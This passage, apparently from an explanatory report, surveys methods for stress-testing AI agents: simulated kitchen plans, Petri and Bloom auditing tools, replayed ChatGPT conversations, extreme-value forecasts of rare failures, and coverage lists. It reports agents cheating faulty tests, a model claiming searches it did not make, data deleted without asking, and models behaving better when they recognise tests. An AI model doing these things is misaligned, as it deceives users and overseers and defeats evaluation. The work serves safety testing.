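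The hazard check gave examples, including raw meat and vegetables on the same cutting board, unwashed hands and uncooked eggs, and the simulator looks for the same kinds of hazard. So the models avoided hidden dangers mainly after being told which ones to look for. A fairer test would leave one hazard, such as appliances left on, out of the prompt and check whether the models still avoided it. The two strongest models also reasoned more with the hazard-check prompt than with the ordinary one, which may account for some of the improvement.

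Reviewing a draft plan against a checklist worked about as well against latent failures as predicting each step. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed their own drafts against a list that included food safety and appliances, 14% and 16% of the revised plans had a latent failure, compared with 17% and 20% when they predicted each step.

The simulator can detect only the hazards programmed into it. Its final check covers food that is contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and appliances left on. A plan that served peanut sauce to a guest with a peanut allergy would presumably pass, because the simulator doesn't model guests.

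SIMMER also tests each plan in only one future, in which everything starts in its listed place and every permitted action works. It therefore tests whether a plan is correct, but not whether it is robust. To test robustness, SIMMER could vary things the agent doesn't control, such as whether the clean board is missing or the stove fails to light. Ten such conditions, each present or absent, would give every recipe 1,024 possible futures, but six well-chosen futures would cover every combination of settings for any two conditions.

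### Situations invented by a model

Lu and colleagues took their tasks from recipe websites. There is no similar library of situations in which an agent might deceive its user or resist being shut down, so developers have language models write them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a tool for this called Petri because the range of possible behaviour had become too large to test by hand.

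A person gives Petri a short instruction describing a situation. An auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation with the tested model, writing the user's messages and the tools' responses. A judge model then scores how the tested model behaved. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 instructions, 70 of them new. In one group of the new instructions, the tested model receives private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. Two auditor models each ran every instruction once, producing 362 conversations per tested model, and three judges scored each conversation.

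People write the instructions, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They drop ideas that seem unlikely to produce an informative result, sometimes after trying them on older models that misbehave more readily. This saves effort but could discard a situation in which only newer models fail. Anthropic also cautions that the absolute scores are largely arbitrary, because they depend on how many of the instructions could provoke a given behaviour. The scores are more useful for comparing models, just as the count of failures in 200 dry futures was more useful for comparing water plans.

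Another tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), starts from a behaviour instead of a situation. A model works out what the behaviour would look like, proposes situations that might provoke it, acts them out with the tested model, and scores the results. Its developers used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, such as encouraging a user's delusions, with three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour and model.

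To check that Bloom measures what it should, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave oddly in ten ways, for example by flattering the user. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour the tester has named. Petri, which lets the auditor explore, is better suited to finding behaviours nobody has named.

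### Situations taken from real use

Williams and colleagues reused real situations instead of inventing them. They took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each one after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. A grader model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Their data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

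Each forecast could be checked against what happened after release. In the 13 cases where a comparison was possible and the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction of the change right 12 times, and OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts got it right seven times. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, mostly because many of the rates had barely changed.

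The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that any remaining error came from differences between their test system and the real one. These differences caused most of the large errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the simulation of the world was a bigger problem than the choice of futures.

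Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that this method can reveal unanticipated risks. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later repeated the simulation for that release, had a model look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and concluded that this process would have found the problem before launch. However, this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they ran the test.

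A sample of a million real conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. Past conversations also can't show what a new model will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. For example, nobody asks an agent to move a database until agents can do that.

Outsiders also lack access to the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) propose that governments and independent researchers use public collections instead. Williams and colleagues tried one from 2023 and 2024. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly close, given that the public conversations were with much older models.

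Users' reactions can point to failures that no test included. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but the request didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. The model didn't ask which the user meant or make a backup. It wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their data.

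Developers discover the failure this way only after somebody has suffered it, but they can then turn it into a test. After incidents with an agent that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the agent and built tests from the failures. It reports that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

### Forecasting a failure that no test has shown

If an agent gets through 1,000 test situations without a failure, the usual rule of thumb is that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. It could still fail nearly 3,000 times in a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same tests by estimating how close each situation came to producing a failure.

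A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Let $p$ be the probability that a request produces a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues calculate $p$ from the probabilities the model gives to each word, or estimate it by running the request many times. They then look at how $p$ rises among the riskiest requests.

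The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Averages of large samples tend to follow a normal distribution. The largest values have similar regularities, and under fairly general conditions their distribution approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. If $p_n$ is the level that one request in $n$ exceeds, this gives

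$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = c + k \ln n$$

for large $n$, where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of $p_n$ by the same proportion. Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, it will be 2.67 for one request in 10,000 (a probability of about 0.2%) and 1.78 for one in 100,000 (about 1.7%). A tester who ran each of 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures, but could still have forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 would fail about once in 60 attempts.

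The forecast is sensitive to its starting points. If one request in 100 had a probability of $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, the exponent would shrink by only a fifth each time, and the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%, even though the test results would be worse.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

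They also varied the standing instructions that give a model its role, such as health assistant or sales agent, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts for the worst role were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 when no role in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. An agent's answers to such questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

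*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same theory to estimate the chance that a given number of future requests will include at least one above a set level of risk. These forecasts are reliable only if future requests resemble the tested ones, and attackers try to send requests that don't. The tester also has to name the behaviour, whereas the Good-Turing rule estimates the chance of a new kind. Some failures, like the one caused by the corrupt backup, also give no warning. If the tests include only nights when the backup works, the probability of a 500-hour loss is zero in all of them, so there is no trend to extend.

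### Whether the tester shares the planner's blind spots

When one model writes the plan and a similar model writes the tests, both may overlook the same danger. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured whether the similar model's tests tend to miss the planner's failures.

Good evidence indicates that the choice of test-writing model matters. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral. They also had four models act out the same situations with models instructed to behave oddly, including one told to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 acted out the situations, that model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model on a ten-point scale. With the other three, the gap was about six points. A tester who used only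 GPT-5 would have concluded that the model barely showed the odd behaviour.

SIMMER offers some evidence that different models share weaknesses, since all six had similar mixtures of failures that stop execution. This fits the earlier finding that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. In OpenAI's coding simulation, GPT-5.4 both predicted the tools' responses and judged whether the sessions looked real, so a wrong response that it also rated as realistic would pass that check.

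But a model can also miss a danger in its own plan that it knows about. GPT-5.4 helped write the kitchen's rules, yet more of its plans had latent failures than any other model's. When given a checklist, it caught most of these failures, so its problem seems to have been attention more than knowledge. Having a model review its own plans may therefore be more useful than the idea of shared blind spots suggests, provided somebody else supplies the checklist.

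Shared blind spots can also make testing look complete. Suppose one model's tests find 40 failures and another's find 30, with 24 in common. If the two work independently, the estimated total is

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50,$$

and since they have found 46 between them, about four remain. But if there are another 50 failures that neither model would ever think of, the overlap stays the same and so does the estimate. Testers could check for this by adding tests from people who know the work, such as cooks or database engineers, and counting how many of their failures both models had missed.

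### One condition that changes everything

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how much a stress test can miss when it leaves out a single condition. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

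When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Testing more lone agents would not have revealed this. If a developer tested 1,000 and 70 cheated, the 95% range for the cheating rate would be about 5.4% to 8.6%, which looks precise. But the rate in actual use would be about 50% if half of the agents there could see an accepted cheat. A coverage list with every type of problem and every level of difficulty would have the same gap unless it also included what the agents' teammates had done.

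Leaving out that condition can also make a safeguard look better than it is. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, but 82% did if the record labelled the cheat as accepted. Adding an AI reviewer to reject cheats only partly solved the problem. The reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

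Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may also depend on the setting. The effect also varied with the problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on another none of 3,055 agents cheated.

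The 94% shows that a developer can't assume results for a lone agent carry over to a team. It isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat at work, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### A coverage list for alignment

A 2026 proposal would apply coverage-driven verification to alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Coverage-driven verification is the cycle, developed by chip designers, of testing and revising the list of what to test. Developers would list the dimensions of the situations a model might face, such as its role, what tempts it to misbehave, and how much harm it could do. They would combine two dimensions at a time and vary everything else at random. For each combination, they would record how thoroughly they had tested it and how often the model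 failed, then add tests and training examples where the results were weak.

The proposal illustrates this with invented figures. An AI chief executive tempted by profit has 23% coverage and a 0.5% failure rate, while an AI assistant tempted by self-preservation has 100% coverage and a 1.1% failure rate. The chief executive's lower failure rate is weak evidence that it is safer. If full coverage means 1,000 runs, the chief executive failed in about one of 230, and the 95% range for its failure rate runs from almost zero to 2.4%, which includes the assistant's 1.1%. The low coverage is the more useful figure, because the developer can use it to decide where to test next.

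The proposal's author has spent years introducing the method to self-driving cars and other complex systems, but calls the case for using it in alignment an argument by analogy. The method may not suit long tasks, because an agent that runs a company for months can get into too many states, under too many conditions, for a list of manageable size to describe. The author considers this perhaps the hardest problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

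Coverage may also be less useful for security, because a low failure rate means few failures only when failures happen by accident. If a model fails in one situation out of 10,000, users will rarely meet that situation by chance, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Likewise, a model that is already working against its developers can wait for the right moment.

The list also has to contain the right dimensions. One of the proposal's examples, "complicating factors", could cover a teammate whose cheating was accepted, but only if somebody thought to add that case. Results like Vaid's are a good source of such cases.

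### When a model recognises the test

A bank can prepare for a scenario its regulator has published. Similarly, a model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody told it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

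A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. In most kinds of standard test, GPT-5.2 rarely or never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, though in one group it did so in 27% of runs. A model might also notice without writing it down.

A model's ability to recognise tests makes its passes less reliable than its failures. A model that destroys a database in a test has shown that it can do so, but one that leaves the database intact may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. In an extreme case, a model might always behave well when it recognises a test and fail 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognised 99% of the tests, the measured failure rate would be about 0.05%, a hundredth of the true rate, and running more tests would not correct the error. Comparisons between models can also mislead, since the model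 that is best at recognising tests may appear to be the safest.

Anthropic tried to make Petri's situations more realistic by rewriting the instructions and having a model filter out implausible messages. On Claude models, these changes together led to a median drop of 47% in how often the tested model mentioned being tested. For most models, misbehaviour rates stayed about the same. Some took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities had become harder to notice. A tester who looked only at the scores could mistake this for better behaviour, but reading the conversations would show whether the model had declined an opportunity or failed to notice it.

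Anthropic has since released an add-on that runs Petri's tests with the instructions and surrounding software a model has in actual use. Replaying real conversations also makes tests hard to recognise, and GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests. But replay only covers situations like those that have already occurred. To see what an agent does after it damages a database and finds every backup corrupt, a tester would probably have to invent the situation and accept that the agent may recognise it as a test.
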